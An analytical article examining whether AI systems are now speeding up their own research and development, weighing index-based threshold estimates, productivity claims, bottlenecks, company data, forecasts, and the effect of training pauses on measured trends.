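Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate whether AI has reached that point. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. From data on many models, they estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute or algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. AI would then sustain its own acceleration if each index point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

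The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research limited by computing power.

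But the average could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 10 of those 16 points, it would have been 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has probably been increasing, since early language models contributed almost nothing to research.

The threshold is also uncertain. They list estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models implies about 4 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, instead of 6.5. The next table shows the same formula with these values, with research inputs still tripling every year.

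| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold with 6.5 points | Threshold with 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 12% |

A gain of 9% per point is well below the threshold in four of the six cases, about level with it in one and above it in one. This is some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but using a different published estimate for a single input can reverse the result.

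Past growth can't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI development with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. The paper shows that the number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid when it is below 1, for example because companies spend more.

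### Why a loop might stall

AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute halves, so efficiency doubles, and then progress stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end when the easy improvements run out.

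They expect these spurts mainly where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. AI could then get much better at making AI programs efficient without getting much better at work that needs judgement. That improvement might barely show up in revenue and adoption.

A shortage of compute could also hold back research, especially since some new algorithms only help in very large training runs. Revenue can ease this limit by paying for more chips, which creates another feedback loop in AI development. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion in spending, according to NDTV Profit. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. If revenue grows linearly from here, the feedback loop will weaken. For now, investors fund much of AI companies' spending based on their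 expectations, so chip purchases can outpace sales for some time.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Exponential growth at that rate would have taken it past 100% in November, so growth has to slow. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, so if Claude leads the quarter of the work that was already quickest, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

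Other figures show AI doing more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to move so much scarce computing power to AI agents if it saw no benefit, but the figure measures the investment, not the return.

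The evidence on speed is weaker. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR later estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, just below that mark. Even a clear twofold acceleration could be a one-time shift to a faster steady pace. Superexponential growth requires the pace to keep rising, and nobody has published a series of doubling times long enough to show that.

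Naam found slow growth in the tasks AI could complete at OpenAI during months when more capable agents should have been speeding up the company's research. This is some evidence against AI accelerating its own development, but better tools might take longer than a few months to produce a better model.

Forecasts depend on which of these events people are predicting. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI might build its successor no faster than people would have.

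### What a pause does to a curve

Companies can also choose to change the pace. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after a security incident involving its AI agents. It paused training of its most capable models again in September after another incident.

A short pause makes a trend look slower than it is. If a quantity doubles every four months but stands still for two weeks out of twelve, an analyst who looks only at those twelve weeks will calculate a doubling time of 4.8 months. Once work resumes, the old doubling time returns, but every later milestone comes two weeks late and the quantity stays about 8% below where it would have been. The real effect of a training pause could be smaller, since researchers can go on planning experiments, or larger if the company also delays releasing its models. An analyst who fits an S-curve to the data could mistake a series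 of pauses for a technical ceiling.

Pausing for two weeks in every twelve would permanently lengthen the doubling time. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models, and the company's prospectus warns that using AI to speed up research may improve its models faster than its safety measures. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

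Local opposition to data centres can slow growth even if no AI company chooses to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
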